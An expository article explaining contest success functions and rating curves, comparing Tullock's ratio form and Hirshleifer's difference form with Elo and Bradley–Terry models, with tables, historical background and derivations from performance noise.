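# Contest success functions and rating curves: how a gap in skill becomes a probability of winning

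## Contests, odds and what a lead is worth

A contest success function is a formula that calculates each side's probability of winning a contest from what every side puts into it. Economists use these functions to model lobbying, lawsuits, advertising and war, where the inputs are things like money, hours or troops. Rating systems in chess and other sports use past results to give each player a number for strength, and a lead in that number implies a chance of winning the next game. In both cases, a curve converts the lead into a probability, which depends as much on the steepness of the curve as on the size of the lead.

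The economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler found that two chess players one standard deviation apart in skill differ by a little over 170 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, according to *Skat and Poker* (2020), a Heidelberg University press release on their study. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a population scatters around its average. A player with a 170-point lead can expect about 73% of the points from one game, counting a draw as half a win. Over a 24-game match, the same player would finish ahead more than 98% of the time, assuming for simplicity that no game ends in a draw and no game affects the next.

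A skill gap gives a much smaller advantage in poker. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used online records covering 456 million instances of one player playing one hand. They ranked players on six months of results, then simulated runs for the best 1% and the worst 1% by drawing random hands from each group's next six months of play. The better group trailed in 47% of runs after ten hands, so on a single hand some of the best players have barely more than an even chance against some of the worst. After 10,000 hands, the better group trailed in only 4% of runs.

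The luck in a single round and the number of rounds that count towards the result explain why the better player's chances differ so much between contests. A bad poker player can win a hand with good cards, for example, but chess has no cards. To measure either effect, we first need a scale on which to state a lead.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Probability is an awkward scale for leads because it cannot exceed 100%. A player who wins 95% of her games cannot gain another ten percentage points, however much she improves. Odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, have no upper limit. A 75% chance of winning means odds of 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1.

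If we assume that odds multiply from one pairing to the next, a 3 to 1 favourite against Ben, Ana, is a 9 to 1 favourite against Carla when Ben is a 3 to 1 favourite against Carla. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this "transitivity of odds" to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The assumption amounts to saying that the cycle in which Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Carla and Carla beats Ana is as likely as the reverse cycle. Real contestants may not fit it. If Carla's style troubles Ana, the odds between them could be anything, and a single number per player won't capture them.

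Where the assumption holds, logarithms make it easier to use because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1 and that of 9 is about 2.2, so, measured in log-odds, Ana's lead over Carla is her lead over Ben plus Ben's lead over Carla. Even odds have a log-odds of zero, and an underdog's odds of 1 to 3 have a log-odds of about −1.1. Statisticians call the log-odds the logit.

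The logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back into a probability p. It looks like a stretched S.

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3.3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4.4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

Each row adds the same amount to the lead and triples the odds. The probability rises by 25 percentage points on the first step, by 15 on the second, and by little more than 2 on the last, so extra lead raises the probability most when the two sides are close. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, where an underdog who climbs from −4.4 to −3.3 triples their chance of winning, from 1.2% to 3.6%, but gains only 2.4 percentage points. How much that gain matters depends on what is at stake.

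### What kind of lead, and a lead in what

Suppose one company spends $100 million on a contest and its rival spends $50 million. Some years later, they spend $1,050 million and $1,000 million. The lead is still $50 million as a difference, but as a ratio it has shrunk from 2 to 1.05.

If the odds equal the ratio of spending, as in the simplest version of the function associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, the bigger spender's chance of winning has fallen from 67% to about 51%. If the odds depend on the difference in spending, as in the alternative that the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed, its chance has not changed. These are rival claims about how the contest works, and knowing that one side has a $50 million lead isn't enough to tell which is correct.

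Only the difference between two chess ratings has meaning. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) point out in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* that the zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves every prediction the same. A player rated 2,000 is therefore not "twice as good" as a player rated 1,000. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. FIDE, the international chess federation, divides the rating difference by 400 before applying the curve, while FIFA, which runs international football, divides by 600. A 200-point lead therefore means an expected score of about 0.76 in chess (also given in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026) and about 0.68 on FIFA's scale. A capability gap or a steepness is hard to interpret without its unit.

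### A chance of winning or a share of the prize

The output of a contest success function can be read as a probability of winning or as a share of the prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that advertise for votes, where each party's probability of taking office equals its share of the total advertising. A party that buys 60% of the advertising has a 60% chance of governing, but the office itself can't be divided. If the advertisers were soft-drink makers instead, the same formula could describe a market that they split 60 to 40, with no luck involved.

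Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, allows the same equation to give either a contestant's probability of winning or their share of the prize. The two are equivalent for a contestant who cares only about the average outcome, since a 60% chance of $100 is worth $60 on average. But the difference matters to anyone who minds risk, because a country that keeps 60% of a disputed province is in a very different position from one with a 40% chance of losing all of it.

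The two readings also call for different evidence. One look at the market is enough to measure a share, but a single election is almost no help in judging whether the winner's chance was 60% or 95%. Estimating that probability requires many contests between sides of known strength. There are millions of such contests in chess and poker, but not in war.

### Decisiveness

Decisiveness is how strongly a given lead changes the odds of winning. The more decisive the contest, the smaller the lead a contestant needs to be nearly certain of winning. The least decisive contest is a coin toss for the prize, where the odds stay even however large the lead. The most decisive is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins, so a lead of one cent is as good as a lead of a million dollars.

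Real contests fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single number in the formulas sets where. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the theory by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, calls the low end "noisy" and the high end "highly discriminating". Hirshleifer called the number the "mass effect parameter", though "decisiveness parameter" is a plainer name.

The Heidelberg economists built a benchmark for a game that is half luck by replacing every other game in their chess records with a coin toss and recalculating the ratings. Although the players' skill was unchanged, the standard deviation of their ratings fell from over 170 points to 45. The standard deviations for poker and the German card game skat were even lower, at no more than 30.

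The result also implies that players' ratings will be closer together in a noisier game, because the Elo curve is the same for every game and noisy results don't support large leads. A 30-point lead in poker and a 170-point lead in chess can each mean that a player is one standard deviation better than the opponent. The poker lead gives an expected score of about 54% in one game, and the chess lead about 73%.

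### How two fields came to the same curves

The first such models came from psychology and chess. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published three papers that used the bell curve to model how people judge which of two things is greater, with applications from physical sensations to social values. The next year the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo turned to chess tournaments, in a paper since translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). Counting wins ranks players fairly only when everyone meets everyone else equally often. Otherwise, a player may owe a good score to weak opponents.

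In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman explains that Zermelo's solution was to give each player a positive number and set a player's probability of winning at that player's number divided by the sum of both players' numbers. Zermelo then looked for the numbers that made the results of the tournament most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, a former world champion and an accomplished mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to express his appreciation and remarked that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

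Zermelo's 1928 paper drew little notice, and the subject lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula, apparently without having heard of Zermelo. Glickman found no citation of the 1928 paper in this literature before 1955, and the 1955 citation concerned a single property of the model. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit two mathematicians, John Moon and Leo Moser, with bringing the paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. By then the formula was known as the Bradley–Terry model, and the number attached to each contestant is now called its Bradley–Terry strength.

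*Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to take logarithms of the strengths before comparing them, since the logarithms fall on a linear scale. An Elo rating is in effect such a logarithm, rescaled. Arpad Elo's system came into use in American chess in the early 1960s, and the world federation adopted it in the early 1970s. Elo did not cite Zermelo either. His model was closer to Thurstone's. As *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) describes it, a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a spread of 200 points. The choice makes little difference in practice, because the bell-curve and logistic versions usually fit the same data very similarly, as Hamilton and colleagues note. The Bradley–Terry model is now used well beyond chess. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry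 model* (2026) lists among the model's uses the training of AI systems on human preferences, where the "players" are things that people compare two at a time.

Economists' work on contests grew out of attempts by several of them in the 1950s and 1960s to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society. Their estimates were surprisingly small, often below a tenth of one percent of national income. Gordon Tullock suspected that the studies had left out the money firms spent competing for these privileges. If a monopoly would bring a firm $100 in profit, the firm would be willing to spend $99 to secure it, and its accounts would then show a profit of only $1.

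According to Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, one journal rejected his paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* as wrong, a second because everybody already knew its argument, and a third as wrong. It appeared in 1967 in a new, obscure journal whose editor had added "Theft" to the title. Anne Krueger, who seems not to have seen the paper, named the idea "rent-seeking" in 1974.

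A theory of people spending money to win a prize needs a rule for who wins. Tullock's 1980 paper "Efficient Rent Seeking" made each side's odds depend on the ratio of what the two had spent. Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005) says that Tullock later illustrated the contest with a lottery, in which contestants buy as many tickets as they like and one ticket is drawn from a hat. A contestant who holds two thirds of the tickets is a 2 to 1 favourite.

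Nine years later Hirshleifer objected that researchers had treated this ratio rule as the only possibility. He proposed making the probability of winning a logistic function of the difference between the two sides' efforts. He argued that both rules apply beyond lobbying, to battles, strikes, lawsuits, election campaigns and sibling rivalry.

By 1989 economists had two functions, each closely matching an older one. Tullock's formula is Zermelo's with spending, raised to some power, in place of strength. Hirshleifer's function has the same shape as the Elo curve. Jia and colleagues note that the ratio and logistic forms are themselves identical up to a logarithmic change of scale, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) uses the same step to derive Tullock's function from a contest between noisy performances. Thurstone's bell curve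 also has an economic counterpart, in models of employees competing for promotion. Jia and colleagues trace the common root to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed functions of this kind to describe how a person chooses among options.

The two fields use the curve in opposite ways, however. A rating official infers strength from results alone, without needing to know whether it came from talent, coaching or rest. An economist starts from the inputs and needs a value for the decisiveness parameter to calculate the odds. Ratings can therefore predict next week's game very well without showing how far the odds would shift if one player doubled her training. To find that out, someone has to record both the inputs and the results of the same contests.

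## The ratio form and the difference form

Tullock's function, the ratio form, makes the odds of winning a power of the ratio of inputs. If two contestants put in x1 and x2, the odds on the first are

odds = (x1/x2)^m

and the first contestant's probability of winning is x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m). The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. With m = 1 the formula describes Tullock's raffle. The table gives the value of a 2 to 1 advantage at other levels of m, and the advantage that a contestant would need for a 90% chance.

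| m | Odds with a 2 to 1 advantage | Chance of winning | Advantage needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 to 1 | 51.7% | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 to 1 | 58.6% | 81 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 2.08 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 1.25 to 1 |

At m = 0.1, no real contestant could outspend a rival by enough to become a safe favourite, while at m = 10 a 25% lead is enough. When the contestants are nearly equal, a 1% lead improves the odds of winning by about m per cent and raises the probability by about m/4 percentage points.

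As m approaches zero, any ratio raised to the power m approaches 1, so the contest becomes a lottery with even odds. As m grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. With m = 10,000, a lead of a tenth of one per cent gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Hirshleifer placed Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat at this limit, because in them the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, calls this potentially misleading. Lanchester's equations can be read as an approximation to a random process, and the approximation works well only when the armies are large and unevenly matched.

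A contest with m > 1 magnifies a lead, and one with m < 1 shrinks it. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), which uses the ratio form as a simple model of combat, calls the first kind "rich-rewarding" and the second "poor-rewarding".

The value of m also depends on what we count as the input. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, treat military capacity as something a state produces from labour, weapons and other purchases. Suppose that capacity grows with the square root of the budget, so that a state must spend four times as much to double it. If m is 3 for capacity, it is 1.5 for money, so a 2 to 1 lead in budget gives odds of 2.8 to 1, while a 2 to 1 lead in capacity gives odds of 8 to 1.

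### Hirshleifer's alternative

In the difference form, the odds are

odds = exp(k(x1 − x2))

where exp(z) means e raised to the power z. The probability of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1))), a logistic curve in the size of the lead. The parameter k does the job of m, but it has a unit. A general who counts battalions of 500 instead of soldiers can keep the same m but has to multiply k by 500. On the chess scale, k is about 0.0058 per Elo point.

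In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the rival's input is 100 and k is 0.04. A lead of 25 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 50 gives 88%. A contestant who puts in nothing still has a 1.8% chance, or 12% if k is 0.02.

Hirshleifer wanted a formula that could leave something to a side that commits nothing. Under the ratio form, that side is certain to lose everything to an opponent that commits any amount. He pointed out that nations sometimes surrender without a fight, and that a victor who meets no resistance still has to spend resources finding and extracting the spoils, so the loser can expect to keep something. This argument works better for shares than for probabilities, because a nation that surrenders has certainly lost the war even if it keeps a tenth of its wealth.

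He also objected to where the ratio form is steepest. Suppose an army faces 100 enemy soldiers and grows by one soldier at a time. If m is 1 or less, the first soldier adds the most to its chance of winning and each later one adds less. If m is above 1, each soldier adds more than the one before until the chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/(2m), and less after that. For m = 3, the turning point is a 33% chance, which the army reaches at 79 soldiers. Hirshleifer thought that the greatest gain in war comes from moving from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more, which is where the difference form is steepest.

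This second objection is weaker than it looks. At m = 10 the turning point is already at 98 soldiers. The objection also depends on adding soldiers one at a time. If the army grows by 1% at a time instead, the ratio form is steepest at parity too, whatever the value of m. Hirshleifer cited curves that the retired army colonel Trevor Dupuy drew for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, but their steepest point generally lay slightly to one side of equal numbers. Dupuy attributed this to the superior effectiveness of German units.

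Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners grow tired or distracted. He did not test this conjecture.

### Squads and armies

Hwang distinguishes the two forms with an example. Suppose that two fighters beat one with probability p. Under the difference form, 1,001 fighters also beat 1,000 with probability p, because the lead is still one fighter. Under the ratio form, 2,000 fighters beat 1,000 with probability p, because the lead is still 2 to 1.

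If p is two thirds, the difference form makes 1,001 fighters 2 to 1 favourites over 1,000, which is hard to believe. It also gives 2,000 fighters odds against 1,000 that take more than 300 digits to write out. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, quote Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, granting that it might seem a fatal objection to the difference form that it treats 1,000 against 999 the same as 3 against 2. An analyst can avoid absurd answers by choosing a much smaller k for armies than for squads, but then k is no longer a constant of the contest. The ratio form gives 2,000 against 1,000 the same odds as 2 against 1, which may understate the larger army's advantage. Hwang notes that fighting effectiveness might grow faster than numbers, in which case the 2,000 should have better odds than the 2.

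Even so, the two forms differ only by a logarithmic change of scale. If the inputs to the difference form are natural logarithms, with m in place of k, the odds are

exp(m(ln x1 − ln x2)) = (x1/x2)^m

The natural logarithms of 2,000 and 1,000 differ by 0.69, and so do those of 2 and 1. Choosing between the forms therefore means choosing a scale for the input. Each extra soldier adds the same amount to an army's log-odds of winning in the difference form, while each doubling does so in the ratio form. Hwang similarly notes that nobody knows the correct unit for fighting effort.

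Hwang also built a formula that contains both. Suppose that the smaller army gains one fighter, and ask how many the larger army must add to keep its odds. Under the difference form the answer is always one. Under the ratio form, an army that is twice as large must add two. Hwang's integrated form sets the answer at (x1/x2)^ρ, where ρ, the "elasticity of augmentation", is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The odds are then

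odds = exp( [k/(1 − ρ)] × [x1^(1−ρ) − x2^(1−ρ)] )

As ρ approaches 1, this becomes the ratio form with k as the exponent. At ρ = 0.5, the probability of winning depends on the difference between the square roots of the inputs. Each column of the table has its own k, set so that two fighters are always 2 to 1 favourites over one.

| Fighters | Odds, difference form (ρ = 0) | Odds, ρ = 0.5 | Odds, ratio form (ρ = 1) |
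|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,001 against 1,000 | 2 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | 1.001 to 1 |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | over 10^300 to 1 | about 3 billion to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The middle column resembles the ratio form when the armies are nearly equal, but in it the larger army is still almost certain to win when it has twice the numbers. Hwang's estimate of ρ for seventeenth-century European battles was close to 1.

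### The assumptions behind each form

In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions imply each formula. He began with five that the two forms share. The first is that the contestants' chances are never negative and add up to 100%. The second is that extra input raises a contestant's own chance and does not raise anyone else's. The third, anonymity, is that only inputs matter, so two contestants who swapped inputs would swap chances. The fourth, consistency, is that if some contestants drop out, the chances of those who remain keep the same proportions to one another. The fifth, independence, is that the chances in this smaller contest do not depend on the inputs of those who dropped out.

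Together, these assumptions imply that a contest works like a raffle in which each contestant's input x earns f(x) tickets, and the chance of winning is that contestant's share of all the tickets. The assumptions don't determine how quickly the number of tickets grows with the input, but one further property does.

That property can be scale invariance, meaning that the chances stay the same when every input is multiplied by the same number. Doubling an input must then multiply its tickets by a fixed factor, whatever the input's starting value. Among continuous functions, only a power of x does this, which gives the ratio form. If the factor is 8, for example, doubling twice multiplies the tickets by 64, the function is x^3, and m = 3. The alternative is translation invariance, meaning that the chances stay the same when every input rises by the same amount. Each added unit must then multiply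 the tickets by a fixed factor. Only an exponential function does this, which gives the difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family of formulas from mixtures of the two properties, with Skaperdas's two formulas as special cases.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages defend scale invariance by arguing that units should not matter when contestants compete with money or regiments. But a change of units does not affect the difference form either, provided that k changes with it. Scale invariance is the stronger claim that the odds would stay the same if both armies really doubled in size. Whether that is true depends on the contest. Jia and colleagues think the ratio form is probably popular because it is mathematically convenient. They add that economists use the difference form less because it leaves several standard models without a stable solution in which each side settles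 on one level of effort. Neither is a reason to think the ratio form is more accurate.

### Can third parties be ignored?

Independence is the most doubtful of the five assumptions. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) state that, in war, it means the outcome between two parties depends only on their own guns. This assumption fails when one of them has to keep half its army on another border.

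Consistency is also open to doubt. Under both assumptions, a new contestant reduces everyone else's chance of winning by the same proportion. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing candidate each have a 50% chance of election, and a second left-wing candidate with the same budget enters. In the general raffle, all three now have a 33% chance. In a real election, the two left-wing candidates might well split their voters and let the right-wing candidate win.

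Cubel and Sanchez-Pages raise a different problem with consistency. It requires a team with no chance of winning a tournament to lose every match against a team whose chance is barely above zero, although hopeless teams do beat other weak teams. They instead assume that the log-odds of a match between two contestants equal the difference between their chances of winning the whole tournament. This assumption also has an awkward result, because a favourite with a 90% chance of winning the tournament would beat an opponent whose chance is just above zero only 71% of the time. They answer a similar worry by noting that the formula they derive from this assumption gives a contestant much weaker than the field no chance of winning the tournament, and that the assumption does not cover such a contestant.

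For two contestants, that formula is a straight line. The chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their effective inputs, limited to between 0% and 100%. A large enough lead therefore guarantees victory, which never happens in Hirshleifer's version. If effective input is the logarithm of actual input, the straight line is also scale invariant, so 2,000 against 1,000 gives the same odds as 2 against 1 even though the formula uses differences.

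Consistency and independence add no constraint when a contest has only two sides, because there is nobody to leave out. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, points out that the proofs need at least three contestants, and that the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy found counterexamples with two. In a single duel, scale invariance requires only that the chance of winning depend on the ratio of inputs, and many S-shaped curves meet that requirement. Assuming that odds multiply across duels between different pairs, as they did for Ana, Ben and Carla, gives the raffle formula again. Since most wars and games have two sides, the axioms support these formulas less than their elegance suggests. Data, or a model of how luck enters a contest, would support them better.

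### Unequal effectiveness, head starts and draws

Both forms give equal chances to contestants with equal inputs. To model a contest that favours one side, economists multiply each side's tickets by a weight, which in the ratio form gives

odds = (a1/a2) × (x1/x2)^m

In a lawsuit, for example, the party with the truth on its side may get more from the same legal budget. In war the favoured side is usually the defender. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this advantage with a single weight, equal to the defender's chance of winning when both sides have the same number of guns.

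Suppose this weight is 75%, so that the defender is a 3 to 1 favourite at equal strength. To reach even odds, the attacker needs nine times as many guns if m is 0.5, three times as many if m is 1, and 1.44 times as many if m is 3. The attacker needs less extra force to overcome a fixed advantage in effectiveness when the contest is more decisive.

A head start gives a contestant some tickets before any input. In Yu's version, a contestant who puts in x holds b + a·x^m tickets, where b is the head start. This removes Hirshleifer's complaint about zero input but gives up scale invariance. In one of Yu's examples, three contestants put in 2, 1 and 0, and each has one free ticket. They hold 3, 2 and 1 tickets, so their chances are 50%, 33% and 17%. If all three double their inputs, they hold 5, 3 and 1, and the chances become 56%, 33% and 11%. The idle contestant's chance falls because the free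 ticket is now a smaller share of the total.

Yu shows that a weaker property still holds. In the first case, the leader's effort makes the second contestant's chance a third lower than if the leader had stayed idle, and the second contestant's effort likewise lowers the leader's chance by a sixth. After the doubling, the reductions are four ninths and two ninths, so the leader's effort has twice the effect in both cases. Yu derives the head-start formula by assuming that this comparison never changes with scale. The formula is easiest to justify when a sponsor actually hands out free tickets. In other contests it can look arbitrary because, as Yu acknowledges, economists have largely failed to derive it from a model of noisy performance.

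Allowing for draws requires another change to the formula. One method is to add a constant number of tickets, s, to the raffle and call the contest a draw if one of them is picked. With m = 1, s = 1 and inputs of 2 and 1, the stronger side wins 50% of the time, the weaker side wins 25%, and 25% of contests are draws. If both inputs rise tenfold, draws fall to about 3%. This might suit a patent race, where both firms can end up with nothing if they spend little, but it would not suit a game in which two strong players draw more often than two weak ones.

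Jia and Skaperdas describe a second method, in which a contest is drawn when the two performances are too close to separate. Each side's chance of winning is its tickets divided by the sum of its tickets and c times its opponent's tickets, where c is greater than 1. With m = 1, c = 2 and inputs of 2 and 1, the stronger side wins 50% of the time, the weaker side wins 20%, and 30% of contests are draws. Raising both inputs tenfold now leaves these probabilities unchanged. Draws become rarer only as the inputs become less equal, falling from 33% when they are equal to 12% when one is ten times the other.

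## How randomness in performance sets the steepness of the curve

Axioms can determine the shape of a contest success function but leave its steepness open, whereas a model of the randomness in performance determines both. Suppose that each side performs at its skill plus some performance noise, the random part of how well it does on the day, and that the better performance wins. If Ana is 200 points stronger than Ben, Ben wins whenever his noise exceeds hers by more than 200 points. If the noise were always twice as large, Ana would need a 400-point lead to have the same chance of winning. This is true for any distribution of the noise, but the distribution determines the formula for the curve.

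### From noise to a formula

In Elo's bell-curve model, where each player has a spread of 200 points, the variances of the two players' independent luck add. The difference between their performances therefore has a standard deviation of √(200² + 200²), or about 283 points. The stronger player's chance of winning is

p = Φ(lead / 283)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this the probit curve. A 200-point lead is 0.71 standard deviations, which gives 76%.

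*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general formula, which lets each contestant have a different spread. A player with a 400-point lead normally wins 92% of the time. If the weaker player's spread doubles to 400 points, the combined spread rises to 447 points and the favourite's chance falls to 81%. An underdog can therefore gain by taking risks, even if they do not improve the underdog's average performance. Luck that helps or hurts both players equally cancels out.

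The logistic curve comes from noise with a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme-value distribution. It is lopsided, with very good days more common than equally extreme bad ones. A player of skill s performs below level y with probability

exp(−e^(−(y − s)/b))

where b is the scale of the noise. This equals G(y)^w, where G(y) = exp(−e^(−y/b)) is the same for everyone and w = e^(s/b) contains the player's skill. If player 1 performs at level y, player 2 falls short of it with probability G(y)^w2. Averaging over all of player 1's possible performances, with u standing for G(y), gives

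p = ∫₀¹ u^w2 × w1·u^(w1 − 1) du = w1/(w1 + w2)

The odds are w1/w2, or exp((s1 − s2)/b), which is the difference form with k = 1/b. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) gives 400/ln 10 as the factor that converts Bradley–Terry log-strengths to chess ratings, so b is about 174 Elo points.

The ratio form needs luck that multiplies the input instead of adding to it. *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) derives it from "inverse exponential" luck, which falls below z with probability exp(−z^(−m)). Log performance is then log input plus log luck, and log luck has a Gumbel distribution with b = 1/m. The previous result then gives the difference form with logarithmic inputs and k = m, which is the ratio form.

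The decisiveness parameter m is therefore the inverse of the noise scale when the input is measured in logarithms. Jia and colleagues report that Jia calls m the "noise" of the contest, which is confusing because a noisier contest has a lower m.

A low m implies that luck has a large effect on performance. At m = 1, about one performance in 15 is more than ten times the median, while only about one in 1,000 is less than a tenth of it. At m = 3, only about one in 1,400 is more than ten times the median.

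### What happens when the noise doubles

Suppose one firm has twice its rival's input and b is 0.5. Then m is 2, and the firm with more input has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of winning. Luck one standard deviation above average, on the logarithmic scale, makes a performance 1.9 times as good as one with average luck.

If the noise doubles, b rises from 1/2 to 1 and m falls from 2 to 1. The same stroke of luck now makes the performance 3.6 times as good. Halving m replaces the odds with their square root, so the larger firm's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a 67% chance of winning.

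The exponent also depends on how much the input adds to performance. If performance grows with x^a before luck enters, then m = a/b. An m of 0.5 could mean that performance is proportional to the input but luck is large (a = 1, b = 2), or that luck is smaller but extra input adds less (a = 0.5, b = 1). A chess player who doubles her training time might barely improve her odds because the extra training adds little skill, even if luck plays little part in chess. Both explanations can fit the same inputs and results, so telling them apart requires measuring how much performance varies when the input stays the same.

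### The tails of the logistic and normal curves

The table compares the logistic curve that chess uses with Elo's original bell-curve model.

| Lead in Elo points | Favourite's chance, logistic | Favourite's chance, normal | Underdog's chance, logistic | Underdog's chance, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.8% | 1 in 2.8 | 1 in 2.8 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 1 in 4.2 | 1 in 4.2 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
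| 800 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 1 in 101 | 1 in 428 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 in 90,000 |

On the logistic curve, every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. On the normal curve, the first 400 points multiply them by about 12, the next 400 by 36 and the third 400 by more than 200. A contest with normal noise becomes more decisive as the lead grows, so it has no constant decisiveness parameter. An analyst who measured k in close games and then applied the logistic curve to a very uneven game would overstate the underdog's chance.

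Both curves could also err in the opposite direction and overstate the favourite's chance at the largest leads. If favourites forfeit 1% of their games through illness or missed trains, no lead can raise their chance of winning above 99%.

Game results rarely show which curve is right. The two curves in the table never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points, and they differ most at leads of around 500 points. If the normal model's spread is 209 points per player instead of 200, they always differ by less than one percentage point. At a 500-point lead, it would take about 900 games for the gap between the curves in the table to reach two standard errors, even if every rating were exactly right. Such games are rare because organisers and websites usually pair players of similar strength.

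In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including results from chess, Go and tennis, and people's votes between language models. They estimated ratings from some of the games, then checked whether adding those ratings improved the model's fit to the rest. If every player had a fixed strength and the logistic curve were right, the ratings would not have improved the fit, but they did in all eight datasets. Players whose skill changes over time would also violate the model, so this result is not evidence for the normal curve.

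Tang and colleagues also compared the predictions of three simple rating systems. TrueSkill, which assumes normal noise, did best in four of the datasets, including chess and Go. Elo or Glicko, which both use the logistic curve, did best in the other four. The margins were small. In chess, the average penalty for inaccurate forecasts was 0.631 for TrueSkill and 0.635 for Glicko, while always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.693. The systems also update ratings in different ways, so the differences in score may not be due to the noise assumption alone.

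The chess players in this dataset averaged about 125 games. Even if a player's strength never changed, a rating from 125 games against equal opponents would have a standard error of about 31 points. At a 500-point lead, an error of that size changes the logistic prediction by nearly a percentage point, which is most of the difference between the curves. The choice between the curves is often made for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) lists easier computation as one reason to use the logistic version.

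Different kinds of luck can produce the same logistic curve between pairs, so even a perfect fit would not show which kind was at work. If inputs are multiplied by luck from an ordinary exponential distribution, two contestants again have odds of x1/x2, although on a logarithmic scale the extreme values of this luck are bad luck. *Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007) links the two kinds of noise to different ways of judging a performance. Gumbel noise suits contests decided by each side's best attempt, such as weightlifting, while its mirror image suits those decided by the worst attempt. The paper's example of the latter is chess, where one blunder can lose an otherwise well-played game.

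With a third contestant, counting best attempts and counting worst attempts no longer give the same odds. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, the leader wins 50% of the time when best attempts count and 53% when worst attempts count. According to Jia and colleagues, when luck multiplies the input, only inverse exponential luck gives the ratio form with three or more contestants.

### The best of many tries

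Hamilton and colleagues describe Thompson and Singh's 1967 argument about how the two main kinds of noise arise. If a performance is the average of many small influences, its noise is close to normal. If the performance is instead the largest of those influences, its noise has an extreme-value distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

A contest of best ideas gives this result exactly. Suppose one company tests 20 ideas and its rival tests 10, all drawn from the same distribution of quality, and the company with the best idea wins. Each of the 30 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first company wins with probability 20/30. In general, if the companies test n1 and n2 ideas, the first company's odds of winning are n1/n2, which is the ratio form with m = 1. This holds for any distribution of quality in which ties are impossible, whether almost all ideas are worthless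 and a rare one is a breakthrough, or all are about equally good. Programs that play the board game Hex come close to the same rule, with computing power in place of ideas.

The exponent m cannot be the number of attempts that a contestant's effort allows, as Jia and Skaperdas interpret it, because multiplying everyone's attempts by the same number leaves m unchanged. If each unit of effort yields three attempts instead of one, a contestant with twice the effort has six attempts against three, and the odds are still 2 to 1. The exponent would change only if attempts grew faster or slower than effort.

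The distribution does matter when one company leads in the quality of its ideas. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and one company's ideas are better by half a standard deviation on average. With one idea each, that company wins 64% of the time. With 1,000 ideas each, it wins about 85% of the time, because very good ideas are several times more common among its ideas than among its rival's. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, outstanding ideas are less rare, and the company with the same advantage wins only 62% of the time with 1,000 ideas each.

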